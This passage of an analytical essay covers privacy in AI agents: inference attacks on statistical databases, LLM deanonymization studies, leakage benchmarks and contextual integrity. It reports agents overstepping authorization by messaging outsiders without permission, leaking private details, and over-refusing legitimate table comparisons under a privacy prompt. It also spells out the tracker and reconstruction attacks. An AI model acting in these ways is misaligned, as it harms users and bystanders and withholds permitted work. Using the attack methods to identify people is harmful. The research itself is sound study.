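Testing can refute a list by finding one unlisted channel, but it can never prove the list complete. A more informative test would run over several rounds. The designer of a working assistant would publish its full list of inputs and outputs, with a proof that covers the harness, the retry code and the connections to other agents. Independent testers at least as capable as the assistant would then change its private data between paired runs and look for differences anywhere outside the list, including in shared storage, logs, response times and the behavior of other agents. After each round, the designer would fix what the testers had found.

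If the testers stopped finding new channels while the assistant could still do most of its errands, we could reasonably rely on a closed interface for that assistant and those services. If each repair led to another channel, as happened in July, a proof about the listed inputs and outputs would be worth much less outside a sandbox. To rule out closure in general, someone would have to prove that any agent able to do a certain class of errands must have an unlisted channel above a certain capacity. Peters-Gill and colleagues' result doesn't prove this, because it relies on an assumption that fails for multi-CaMeL, which keeps tool results out of instructions.

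## Is information that an agent infers information that has leaked?

Even with a complete list of an agent's outputs, we still don't know what other people can infer from them, or what the agent can infer from its inputs. Goguen and Meseguer set inference aside when they defined noninterference. That was reasonable for an operating system, but language models are very good at drawing conclusions about people. Managers of statistical databases faced the same problem decades earlier, in a form simple enough that they could calculate what could be inferred.

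### Two totals and one salary

Suppose a company publishes salary totals but keeps individual salaries secret. The ten people in one department earn 600,000 in total, and the nine other than the director earn 450,000. Anyone who sees both totals can subtract to learn that the director earns 150,000. More generally, Denning and Schlorer explain in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that a statistic carries small traces of the data behind it, so someone who correlates enough statistics can recover facts about one person.

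If the salaries are labelled high (secret), noninterference forbids releasing either total. Delimited release allows both totals if the designer has approved them. It then also allows the release of the director's salary, which the designer did not name, because any two payrolls with the same two totals must also have the same director's salary.

An obvious remedy is to refuse totals for small groups. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed how to get around it. Say the company has 100 employees and refuses any total that covers fewer than 10 people or more than 90. (Without the upper limit, one could subtract a total for 99 people from the total for everybody.) A tracker is a harmless characteristic that splits the staff into two large groups, such as working in the northern office. Write $q(C)$ for the total salary of the people with characteristic $C$, and let $T$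 be the tracker. Then, for a $C$ that only the director has,

$$q(C)=q(C \text{ or } T)+q(C \text{ or not } T)-q(T)-q(\text{not } T)$$

because the four permitted totals count everybody else equally often with a plus and a minus sign. If the director works in the south, the totals might be:

| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| North, or the director | 41 | 2,350,000 |
| South, or the director | 60 | 3,600,000 |
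| North | 40 | 2,200,000 |
| South | 60 | 3,600,000 |

The first two add up to 5,950,000 and the last two to 5,800,000, a difference of 150,000. The person asking doesn't need to know which office the director works in.

No single query here is improper, so checking each query separately will miss the problem. *Secure Databases* (1979) concludes that access controls which track flows are unsuited to protecting a database because they don't account for information already given out. The capacity ranks in FIDES have much the same limitation, since ten yes-or-no answers rank no higher than one. A database could keep a history of its answers and refuse the fourth query, but two users who shared their answers could still make the inference.

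### Why small errors don't help

The company could instead publish slightly wrong totals. Dinur and Nissim proved in 2003 that this fails if the errors are small and there are many questions. Suppose that each of $n$ people has a secret yes-or-no attribute, and that the database will say how many people in any chosen group have it, with an error of at most $E$. An attacker who has all the answers can search for a list of $n$ guesses that fits every answer to within $E$, and will find one because the true list fits.

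The list it finds must be nearly correct. Some people may have the attribute but be marked on the list as not having it. The list's count for this group is zero, and the true count is the size of the group. Both are within $E$ of the published answer, so the group has at most $2E$ members. The same argument applies to people wrongly marked as having the attribute, so at most $4E$ guesses are wrong in total. With 10,000 people and errors of up to 50, the attacker guesses correctly for at least 98% of the people.

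Nobody can ask about every possible group of 10,000 people, but Dinur and Nissim also found an efficient attack that needs only on the order of $n\log^2 n$ random questions, as long as the errors are well below $\sqrt n$. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* traces the definition of differential privacy directly to this discovery. According to the blog *Ted is writing things*, scientists at the US Census Bureau attacked some of the bureau's own 2010 statistics, which it had protected with a secret swapping method. The attack was simple, needed few resources, and worked much better than they expected. The bureau chose differential privacy for the 2020 census.

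### Harmless items that are sensitive together

Aggregation is a related problem in which a collection is more sensitive than any single item in it. An agency might let any employee give out a colleague's telephone number but restrict access to the full directory, because it shows how many people work on what.

Ordinary labels handle this badly. The join of low and low is low, so a harness that combines a hundred public items labels the result public. A designer can give each item its own type, as in Denning's medical and financial records, and allow no outsider to receive two particular types together. But this protects only the combinations that the designer thought of, and there are usually too many combinations to list. Sweeney showed that a postcode, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents,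 extends the problem from one database to an agent's whole execution, which may reveal the pieces over many steps and sessions.

For a long time, the labor involved protected most people. Somebody had to collect the pieces and see what they added up to.

### What models infer from ordinary writing

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of that labor language models could take over. The researchers collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and labeled the profiles by hand for eight attributes, including age, income and location. They then had nine models infer the attributes from the comments alone. GPT-4, the most accurate, was right on its first guess about 85% of the time. It placed one writer in Melbourne because of a remark about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic maneuver used there. The researchers estimated that using the models cost a hundredth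 as much as using human labelers. They also found that commercial tools for removing personal details did not prevent the inferences.

The 85% applies only to attributes that the human labelers could find or infer themselves. They assigned 1,184 of 4,160 possible labels, and the rest weren't scored.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether models could go beyond inferring somebody's city and job and work out who they are. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, so the correct matches were known. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. The models then had to find each person's account in a pool of candidates, or abstain.

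When 90% of its proposed matches were correct (its precision), the system correctly matched 68.3% of people (its recall) with 1,000 candidates and 55.2% with about 89,000. An older statistical method, adapted from a 2008 attack on anonymous film ratings, had a recall of 0.1% on the same task. A liking for one film does not identify a person, but an aggregation of such preferences can. In another test, which used only Reddit posts about films, recall rose from 3.1% for people with one film in common between their two sets of posts to 48.1% for people with ten or more.

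These recall figures are probably too high for people who try to stay anonymous. Somebody who links a forum account to a professional profile isn't hiding, and every person in the main test had a match in the pool. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both points and estimate from their Reddit data that recall would fall to about 9% at the same precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. They don't claim that the models find clues a skilled investigator would miss, but the models use the same clues for a few dollars.

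### What a reply gives away

An agent can be the source of such clues as well as the reader. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five models the memory of a simulated user and had them answer routine messages about hotels, meals and travel. The memory included records that pointed to a sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble, in one condition but not in the other. A separate model then read each reply and made up to three guesses about the sender's private attributes. Huang and colleagues measured leakage by how much more often the guesses were right when the records were in memory. They scored only tasks the agent could complete without those records.

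A typical failure was a hotel booking that asked for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. It never mentioned diabetes. The table gives the share of cases in which the reply named the attribute outright and the share in which the other model could infer it, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that told the agent not to overshare:

| Model | Named, ordinary prompt | Inferred, ordinary prompt | Named, privacy prompt | Inferred, privacy prompt |
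|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The agents wrote five replies in each case, and one revealing reply was enough for the case to count, so the rate for a single email would be lower. But a recipient who knows the user might guess better than a stranger. The models completed about as many tasks with the privacy prompt as without it. For GPT-6.1 Sol under the privacy prompt, deleting the names of the conditions from the memory only reduced the share of cases in which the first guess was right from 21.0% to 20.6%, which again shows the weakness of word filters.

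When a recipient infers the diabetes from the reply, information has fairly clearly leaked. Huang and colleagues compare runs with and without a secret, much as a test of noninterference does, and the secret changes what the recipient can conclude.

### One inference, several verdicts

It is harder to say whether information has leaked when an agent infers it from data it was free to read. Suppose a landlord's AI agent looks up Ines, who has applied for a flat. It finds her review of a wig shop, a record that she withdrew from a charity run, and a photograph she posted from a hospital café. It concludes that she is having cancer treatment and tells the landlord.

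Noninterference holds here however intrusive the report is, because every input is public and there is no high data to vary. If the illness itself were treated as the secret, since it caused the posts, then even repeating one of her posts would violate the property. A harness also couldn't label the illness, because it isn't an input.

Leakage measured in bits is also zero if the landlord could have read the posts himself. Such measures assume an observer who draws every conclusion that the available data supports, so a summary of known facts adds nothing. Real landlords don't spend an evening piecing together an applicant's medical history, and the measures don't account for the effort the agent has saved the landlord. Delimited release also ignores effort when it treats publishing an encrypted file as equivalent to publishing the file itself.

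The test in differential privacy is whether a conclusion depends on one person's data. In the standard example, a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer who reads it charges a smoker named Rafael more. The study may have used Rafael's records, but it would have reached the same conclusion without them. By this test, the insurer's conclusion is knowledge about smokers in general.

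The conclusion about Ines is different because it depends on her own posts. If her posts were a protected record, an agent with a small ε could tell the landlord almost nothing about her. But differential privacy protects only the records that a designer places in the dataset, and a designer has little reason to include public posts.

Contextual integrity, which judges a flow by the norms of its social context, may condemn both the insurer and the landlord. An applicant's health is none of a landlord's business, whether the landlord learned it from a stolen file or from three public web pages. Whether Rafael has a complaint depends on what a society lets insurers take into account. Here are the verdicts on these cases and two earlier ones:

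| Case | Noninterference | Differential privacy | Contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director's salary from two exact totals | Violated, if salaries are high | Violated | Violated, if pay is confidential there |
| Rafael's premium after the study | Violated, if the study's records are high | Satisfied, with enough noise | Depends on the norms of insurance |
| Landlord's report from public posts | Satisfied | Silent, unless the posts are protected records | Probably violated |
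| Hotel booking that suggests diabetes | Violated | Violated, unless the records barely change the reply | Probably violated, if the hotel has no need to know |

Contextual integrity comes closest to what most people would say about the landlord, but it relies on norms that somebody has to supply. The other two require only that the data be labeled.

### Harm that builds up across sessions

KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, apply contextual integrity to chains of events. They call a privacy harm compositional when it meets these conditions:

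1. Each step is lawful on its own.
2. Each step is necessary, so the harm would not have happened without it.
3. The whole chain carries information out of the context in which the person shared it, against the norms of that context or a law that protects the information, and this has a real effect on the person.

In their main example, a cancer survivor lives in a country whose law lets her keep a past diagnosis from insurers. She tells a chatbot that she is afraid the cancer will return, and the chatbot's memory feature, which she has switched on, stores this. Later she asks it to help with an insurance questionnaire. Its draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a career break for her health. She submits the draft, and the insurer's software, which has no access to the chatbot, rates her as a higher risk.

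KC and colleagues argue that a review of any one step would find nothing to correct. The chatbot's operator would check that the memory was secure, and the insurer would check that its software treated its inputs fairly. They also consider the objection that the second step was already unlawful, because European law limits the purposes for which a company may reuse personal data. They reply that "personalised assistance" is a purpose broad enough to cover this reuse. The paper is a legal argument without experiments and leaves open which chains do the most harm in practice.

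Information-flow control would do better here than KC and colleagues' account of the law suggests. If the harness had stored the first conversation with a label that excluded insurers, as *SPA* stores labels with its results, the draft would have inherited the label, and the harness could have warned the user before she sent anything. But somebody would have had to attach the label when she confided in the chatbot, long before any insurer was involved. The warning would also fail if she approved the draft without realizing what an underwriter would infer from "regular follow-ups".

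There is still little evidence on how much accumulates. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) proposes a useful measure, the share of a simulated user's 24 attributes that a model can correctly infer from everything an agent has recorded about that user. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an agent with web access 30 real ChatGPT conversations from which they had removed names and other identifiers. The agent correctly named one person by combining details across the conversations, but most of the conversations supported only a rough profile.

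### Restricting inference without restricting thought

People rarely object to inference itself. A nurse on a bus may notice that a stranger's hands tremble in a way that suggests Parkinson's disease. People would blame her for telling the stranger's employer, but not for noticing.

A rule for agents could take the same approach. A harness can check what an agent looks up, saves and sends, though it can't observe the model drawing a conclusion. It could refuse searches about people unrelated to the task, and it could treat any statement about a person's health as high even when every source was public. The second rule needs a judge to recognize such statements, and the judge would have the same trouble with paraphrase that FlowSeal has.

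Forbidding the inference itself could also make an agent less discreet. To leave the medical supplies out of a hotel booking, an assistant has to work out what the hotel would conclude from them. Huang and colleagues recommend asking only whether the room has a refrigerator, which takes more inference than giving the reason.

Ko and colleagues tested the effect of a prompt that tells agents not to identify people. Each agent received two small tables, one of them anonymous, with exactly one person in both. The user asked an ordinary business question, for example whether customers who write reviews spend more. Without the privacy prompt, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 46 of 60 cases, and GPT-5 did so in 8. With it, the figures fell to 4 and 0. Average task scores also fell, from 0.97 to 0.92 for Claude 4.5 and from 0.87 to 0.77 for GPT-5.

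The prompt hurt task performance much more when the user asked for a particular customer by name or number. In that case, it cut Claude 4.5's identifications from 98% to 3%, but the model's task score dropped from 0.99 to 0.45 because it also refused legitimate comparisons between the tables. The test counts only matches that appear in the dialogue, so it can't show whether the prompt stopped the inference or just kept the agent from writing it down. The difference may not matter much to the person in the table unless the agent later acts on an inference it didn't write down.

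### Defences for the person who writes

People can also try to protect their own text before an agent reads it. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that finds the words most useful for inferring an attribute and rewrites them. On a set of synthetic comments, it reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 71% to about 27%. The effect varied by attribute. With Llama 2 13B as the attacker, accuracy on location fell from 74% to 7%, but accuracy on gender fell only from 79% to 53%, roughly the rate of random guessing with two options.

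Yan and colleagues' second method leaves the text unchanged and appends a string of words chosen to make the attacker's model refuse. Together, the two methods reduced the attacker's accuracy to below 5% on the open models tested. An attacker who guessed at random after each refusal would still have been right about 13% to 16% of the time. Finding the string requires access to a model's internal probabilities, so they could not optimize it for closed models such as GPT-4o. A more basic weakness is that an attacker who notices an odd string at the end of a comment can delete it.

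Model providers could try to detect and block attempts to identify people. Lermen and colleagues list this among possible measures, along with limits on bulk access to posts, but they did not test any of them and are pessimistic about detection. Their own system worked by summarizing, searching and ranking, which harmless agents also do routinely.

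## Who decides which flows are allowed?

We can use contextual integrity to object to the landlord's report on Ines only if we already assume that landlords shouldn't learn about applicants' illnesses. Every relaxation of noninterference depends on a similar judgment. Somebody has to specify which function a program may release, choose the permitted causal paths, or decide which facts a purpose authorizes. That judgment could come from the user, whoever shared the information, the law, or a model that has learned what people usually accept.

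### The five parameters of a flow

Helen Nissenbaum introduced the theory of contextual integrity in 2004. According to the summary in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026), each norm describes a flow by five parameters: the sender, the receiver, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information may pass, such as consent, a legal duty or a professional role. A flow is appropriate if it conforms to the norms of its context, so the same fact can be fine to tell one person and wrong to tell another.

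Suppose three people write to Ines's assistant about Tuesday at two, when she has her oncology appointment. In each reply, the assistant is the sender, acting on Ines's behalf, and Ines is the subject.

| | Colleague | Family doctor | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A meeting at that time | The date of her next oncology visit, to plan a blood test | A sales call at that time |
| Transmission principle | Coworkers share their availability so they can work together | Doctors receive health information in confidence, for treatment | None beyond ordinary courtesy |
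| Appropriate reply | She is busy at two but free at four | The date and time of the visit | A polite refusal |

A label that only distinguishes high from low would treat the doctor like the stranger. A list of permitted readers works better because it can include the doctor and leave out the other two. But suppose the doctor also organizes a tennis club and asks its members who can play on Tuesday. The receiver and the fact are the same as before, so the reader list would let the assistant mention the oncology visit, which most people would find out of place in a message about tennis.

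The subject matters too, which is why Ines's wishes alone don't settle who may hear about Tomas's job interview.

### When a practice is new

A flow that breaks an established norm is presumed to be a violation, but it may turn out to be justified. If the flow belongs to a new practice, Nissenbaum's test is whether the old norm is worth defending, given the interests and preferences of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context.

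For example, Ines's assistant and a colleague's assistant might start telling each other the reasons for appointments, to work out which is easier to move. No person reads the exchange. Under the established norm, colleagues learn when somebody is busy but not why. The new practice would save both people some emails, but it would copy Ines's diagnosis to a system she doesn't control and take away her choice of whom to tell. People can also arrange meetings well enough without knowing each other's reasons. The old norm therefore seems worth keeping. But the test doesn't specify how to weigh these considerations, so someone who spends half the day rescheduling might come to a different conclusion.

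### Claims that an agent cannot check

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the five parameters to an agent's actions as well as its disclosures. The transmission principle then becomes the authority for the action, and outsiders often make claims about that authority. In one of the paper's examples, someone emails to ask for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. An agent that ignores such claims will block genuine approvals, but one that believes them will also act on false ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every falsified context without blocking some legitimate flows.

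Their proof compares two situations in which the agent has exactly the same information $o$, including what it has verified and what it has only been told. In one situation the claim is true and the action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker invented the claim and the action is inappropriate. Let $\pi(o)$ be the probability that the agent acts when it has this information. Then

$$\underbrace{\pi(o)}_{\text{acts on the false claim}}+\underbrace{1-\pi(o)}_{\text{refuses the true one}}=1$$

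so at least one of the two errors has a probability of one half or more. Making the agent more cautious only exchanges one error for the other. The strict integrity rule in FIDES amounts to setting $\pi(o)$ to zero for claims from untrusted sources, which is why it blocked so many legitimate banking tasks.

Some policies can still be better than others even though the theorem holds. Suppose that one such claim in 100 is false, that refusing a true claim does 1 unit of harm, and that acting on a false one does 50. Acting on every claim then does an average of 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 units of harm per claim, while refusing every claim does 0.99. Acting is better, but an attacker who learns of this policy can send more false claims. Refusing becomes better once more than about 2% of claims are false.

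Verification makes a more fundamental difference, because it removes the proof's assumption that the agent has the same information whether a claim is true or false. Suppose a new clinic writes that Ines has agreed to share her appointment dates with it. The assistant could ask Ines or look for a signed consent form. If its check exposes 95% of false claims and confirms 98% of true ones, an assistant that follows the result acts on 5% of the false claims and refuses 2% of the true ones, so the two error rates add up to 7% instead of 100%.

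Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that verification can remove the ambiguity, and that they have not proved that every deployment contains a pair of indistinguishable situations. They expect such pairs to become more common as agents gain autonomy, because each kind of check covers only some claims and attackers can keep inventing new contexts. This forecast is more convincing for some claims than for others, because an assistant can verify a sender's identity or Ines's consent much more easily than a warning that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. A designer could require verifiable evidence before the assistant discloses anything about Ines's health, but accept unverified claims when the worst outcome is an unnecessary meeting.

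The theorem also takes the norm as given. An agent that could verify every fact would still need somebody to decide which actions are appropriate given those facts.

### Permission that spreads to another request

Agents also misjudge their authority when nobody is deceiving them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague forwards an outsider's email to the user's assistant along with two requests. The user has authorized one request, such as creating a ticket in an internal system, but not the other, which is to write to the outsider, for instance to confirm a commitment to a vendor. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%.

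In these runs, the user had said what the agent was allowed to do but not what it wasn't, so one could see some of the failures as generous readings of a vague instruction. When the user added that external messages needed her approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Much of the problem apparently came from leaving that norm unstated. A harness can also keep permission for one action from extending to others by approving one exact call at a time, as *APPA* does with its rulings.

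### Leak rates on four benchmarks

Several benchmarks from 2026 measure how well agents follow norms of this kind when there is no attacker. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tests 15 agents on AgentCIBench, which has 117 everyday tasks. In a typical failure, the user asks an agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, and the agent includes personal items from the same shopping list. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built AgentCIScope, which has 936 tasks in 11 applications such as email, calendars and Slack, and used it to test 12 combinations of model and harness. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests five models on 389 tasks with working mail, chat and calendar services.

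The fourth, PrivacyBench, comes from Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyFlow*. It has 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences, and new emails and events arrive between the tasks. Every sensitive fact has a hidden list of the people who may know it, and an agent can complete each task without telling anybody else. The table gives the share of tasks, or of whole sequences, in which an agent leaked something:

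| Benchmark | Lowest leak rate | Highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCIBench | 13.7% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 98.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| AgentCIScope | 32.5% (Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code) | 94.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google ADK) |
| AgentPrivArena | 33.4% (GPT-5.4) | 58.8% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |
| PrivacyBench, tasks | 10.5% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 31.9% (Kimi K2) |
| PrivacyBench, sequences | 47.1% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 87.0% (Kimi K2) |

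Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest leak rate on one benchmark and the lowest on another. The two benchmarks differ in the other models tested and in how the researchers chose the tasks. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak. Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios that provoked leaks, and they use their figures to rank agents, not to estimate leak rates in ordinary use. PrivacyBench includes deliberate traps, but its tasks were not selected by whether an agent leaked. Its rates per task are probably closer to those in ordinary use, although they too come from invented people and mailboxes.

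Completing a task is not evidence that an agent kept private information private. In PrivacyBench, between 86% and 92% of the leaks happened in tasks that the agents otherwise completed, so a user who checks only whether the job is done would miss most of them. The leak rate also varies with the agent harness. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of the AgentCIScope tasks when it ran in Claude Code and in 43.6% when it ran in OpenClaw, another harness. Over five attempts at each task, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose to 46.0% in Claude Code and 58.0% in OpenClaw.

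The agents that Guo and colleagues tested protected credit card details and social security numbers fairly well, leaking them 17.1% and 29.4% of the time on average. They leaked personal preferences 84.7% of the time and booking details 76.5%. This suggests that models have learned which types of information are usually sensitive, but not to check whether a particular receiver should have them. Ines's assistant would then protect her card number fairly well but might tell a client which hotel she is staying at.

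### Who wrote the norms for the tests?

These results depend on what the researchers counted as a leak. Guo and colleagues started from seven privacy laws, then had a language model judge each disclosure as a privacy fundamentalist, a pragmatist and someone unconcerned about privacy. They kept only the cases judged inappropriate in all three roles. Language models also wrote the scenarios for AgentCIBench and PrivacyBench and specified what the agent should withhold, and the researchers checked some of this output by hand.

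Staab and colleagues showed how much such judgments can matter when they tested an agent on PrivacyLens, an older benchmark. The automatic evaluation reported 91 privacy failures. On closer inspection, only 47 were the agent's fault, 35 were mistakes in the test cases or by the judge, and nine were highly ambiguous. AgentPrivArena takes its scenarios and its lists of protected facts from PrivacyLens, so some of the leaks it reports may not be real.

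Wang and Zhang also varied the norm while keeping everything else the same. Before an agent sent a message, another model checked it against one of three criteria and could generalize or block parts of it. On average, agents leaked in 46.8% of tasks without this check. A check for personal data about other people reduced the rate to 26.5%, a check for anything unnecessary to the task reduced it to 19.7%, and a check based on contextual integrity reduced it to 17.8%. The agents remained about equally helpful. The choice of norm matters, but the advantage of contextual integrity over necessity is small, and the list of protected facts came from a benchmark built on contextual integrity.

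### Reusing the decisions people have already made

An agent can sometimes rely on decisions people have already made about who may see what. People make these decisions whenever they address an email, share a folder or set a calendar to show only their busy hours. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the resulting lists of readers as the release policy for Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES. The harness runs tool calls that pass the policy and asks a person about the rest.

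They propose measuring an agent's autonomy by how often it has to ask. One measure counts the approvals needed across all the tasks that the agent completes. Another is the share of tasks it can complete with at most $k$ approvals each, where $k=0$ means full autonomy. These were the results on AgentDojo with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model:

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without asking |
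|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Same agent with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Earlier comparisons made label checks look burdensome because the unprotected agent never had to ask for approval. Many commercial agents must get approval for each consequential action, and compared with them, an agent with label checks asks less often. Prudentia reduces the requests further by telling the model about the labels and rules before it plans. It can also ask the user to trust a document once. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user approves the email instead of ten separate actions.

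Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out a similar shortcut for secrets. They argue that whether an agent may send out private information depends so much on the situation that a person should judge each call. Their counts assume that the person would approve every flagged call in a completed task. As in Microsoft's policy for Teams, the agent can send a message without asking if nothing untrusted influenced it. The figures therefore show how often an agent must ask for approval in order to stop planted instructions. An assistant that asked Ines about every new disclosure might interrupt her much more often.

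An advantage of reader lists is that the people who shared the information decide who may see it. But the lists record only who may see something, not for what purpose, so they can't distinguish the doctor's medical question from the tennis club's. They are also often broader than anyone intended, for instance when an employee opens a folder to the whole company to save time.

### Asking only about new releases

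A person can judge the cases that lists don't cover, but only so many of them. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia in March 2026. They expect that asking for consent to every decision would fail in the same way as cookie banners, which people have learned to click away. Kolluri and colleagues warn of the same fatigue. One workshop proposal is for agents to learn what their users want and ask only when they depart from what is expected, though where to set that threshold remains open.

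For Ines, this might mean that the assistant never asks before telling a colleague that she is busy but does ask before telling anyone that she is ill. The harness then needs a rule for when a release is new. Using the five parameters, it could treat a release as familiar if Ines has approved the same type of information about the same subject, for the same kind of receiver and under the same transmission principle. But somebody must still decide how broadly to define each kind of receiver. If all coworkers count as one kind, Ines's permission to tell her closest colleague about the illness extends to the whole company.

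Current models differ greatly in how often they ask the user before disclosing information. PrivacyFlow, the defence that Staab and colleagues tested on PrivacyBench, plans each disclosure in advance and can consult the user when it is uncertain. Gemini 3.8 Flash consulted the user in 3.1% of tasks and GPT-5.4 in 89.4%. Counting user-approved disclosures as acceptable raised the share of sequences that GPT-5.4 completed adequately and without a leak from 69.9% to 98.2%. However, the user was another language model that accepted most proposals, so this gain mostly reflects how often GPT-5.4 asked. A real person consulted on about nine in ten tasks would probably stop reading the questions or stop using the assistant.

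Consent can also come too late. In an example from Jenkins and colleagues, an agent gives the user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to another. The first restaurant still has the address, even if the user would never have chosen to deal with that restaurant. If a user withdraws consent halfway through a task, the withdrawal may not reach other agents already working on the task.

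Some decisions aren't the user's to make. Ines can approve a message that mentions Tomas's interview, but Tomas has never used her assistant, and it doesn't ask him. Jenkins and colleagues raise this problem of bystanders but don't solve it. The assistant could ask Tomas too, but the request itself might reveal that somebody has asked about his plans.

### Learning the norms from people

A model could instead learn which releases people accept. Staab and colleagues describe several attempts. In one, researchers rewarded a model for considering whether each detail was necessary for the task. In another, they trained small models on 3,516 human judgments. Telling a model to respect privacy does much less. In PrivacyBench, such an instruction changed the share of tasks without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash the share fell slightly.

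PrivacyFlow has the model work through each planned disclosure, including where the information came from, why its creator shared it, and what the receiver could infer from it. The model isn't retrained. This reduced the number of leaking tasks by 53% to 80%, but between 18% and 41% of sequences still contained a leak. Task performance also fell, slightly for Gemini 3.8 Flash and sharply for DeepSeek V3.2. Nothing forces the agent to follow the resulting plan, so PrivacyFlow doesn't offer the kind of guarantee that label checks do.

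An agent can also learn from its own user's past requests. In another experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, a user allowed an agent to carry out certain requests from another person, who then asked for something the user hadn't allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these excessive requests with no history, and 7.0% after seeing earlier requests that were allowed. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. Both models still carried out nearly all the allowed requests. But learning from history also carries a risk, because someone who controls the early requests can teach the agent a norm that suits them.

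Learning also requires choosing whose judgments to learn from. If most people don't mind colleagues knowing about a dentist's appointment, a model trained on their judgments will mention Ines's to a colleague even if she minds. Her own history could correct this, but only after she has objected at least once, when the colleague has already been told.

### Do agents' contexts have settled norms?

All these replies assume there is a norm to find. The experts at the Valencia workshop disagreed about this. Some wanted to discard contextual integrity because agents do not yet act in a setting with well-defined norms, while others thought its central idea was sound and only its application had to change. Jenkins and colleagues do not settle the dispute, but they conclude that new theory is necessary, partly because agents work across many contexts at once and help shape the norms they are supposed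 to follow.

The sceptics' position seems too strong for much of what Ines's assistant does. People have long had views about what a secretary may tell a colleague, a doctor or a salesman, and those views don't obviously depend on whether a person or software writes the reply. The position is more persuasive for exchanges with no close precedent, such as two assistants comparing the reasons for their users' appointments. Nissenbaum's test can help there if an old norm applies. If none does, people can still weigh the interests and values involved, but they have no established practice to fall back on when they disagree.

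The benchmarks can't settle the dispute, because their designers tried to leave out unclear cases. Guo and colleagues, for instance, kept a case only if three very different attitudes to privacy led to the same verdict. Researchers could learn more by asking people to judge two sets of cases, one in which a human assistant passes on the information and one in which agents exchange it among themselves. If people agreed about as often in both, agent designers could reasonably build on existing norms. If they agreed much less about the agents, a model trained on their answers would learn an average of conflicting opinions.

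The timing of such a study would matter because, if assistants start exchanging reasons before anyone has considered whether they should, people may get used to it. A model that later learned its norms from common practice would classify the exchange as acceptable because assistants had already made it common.
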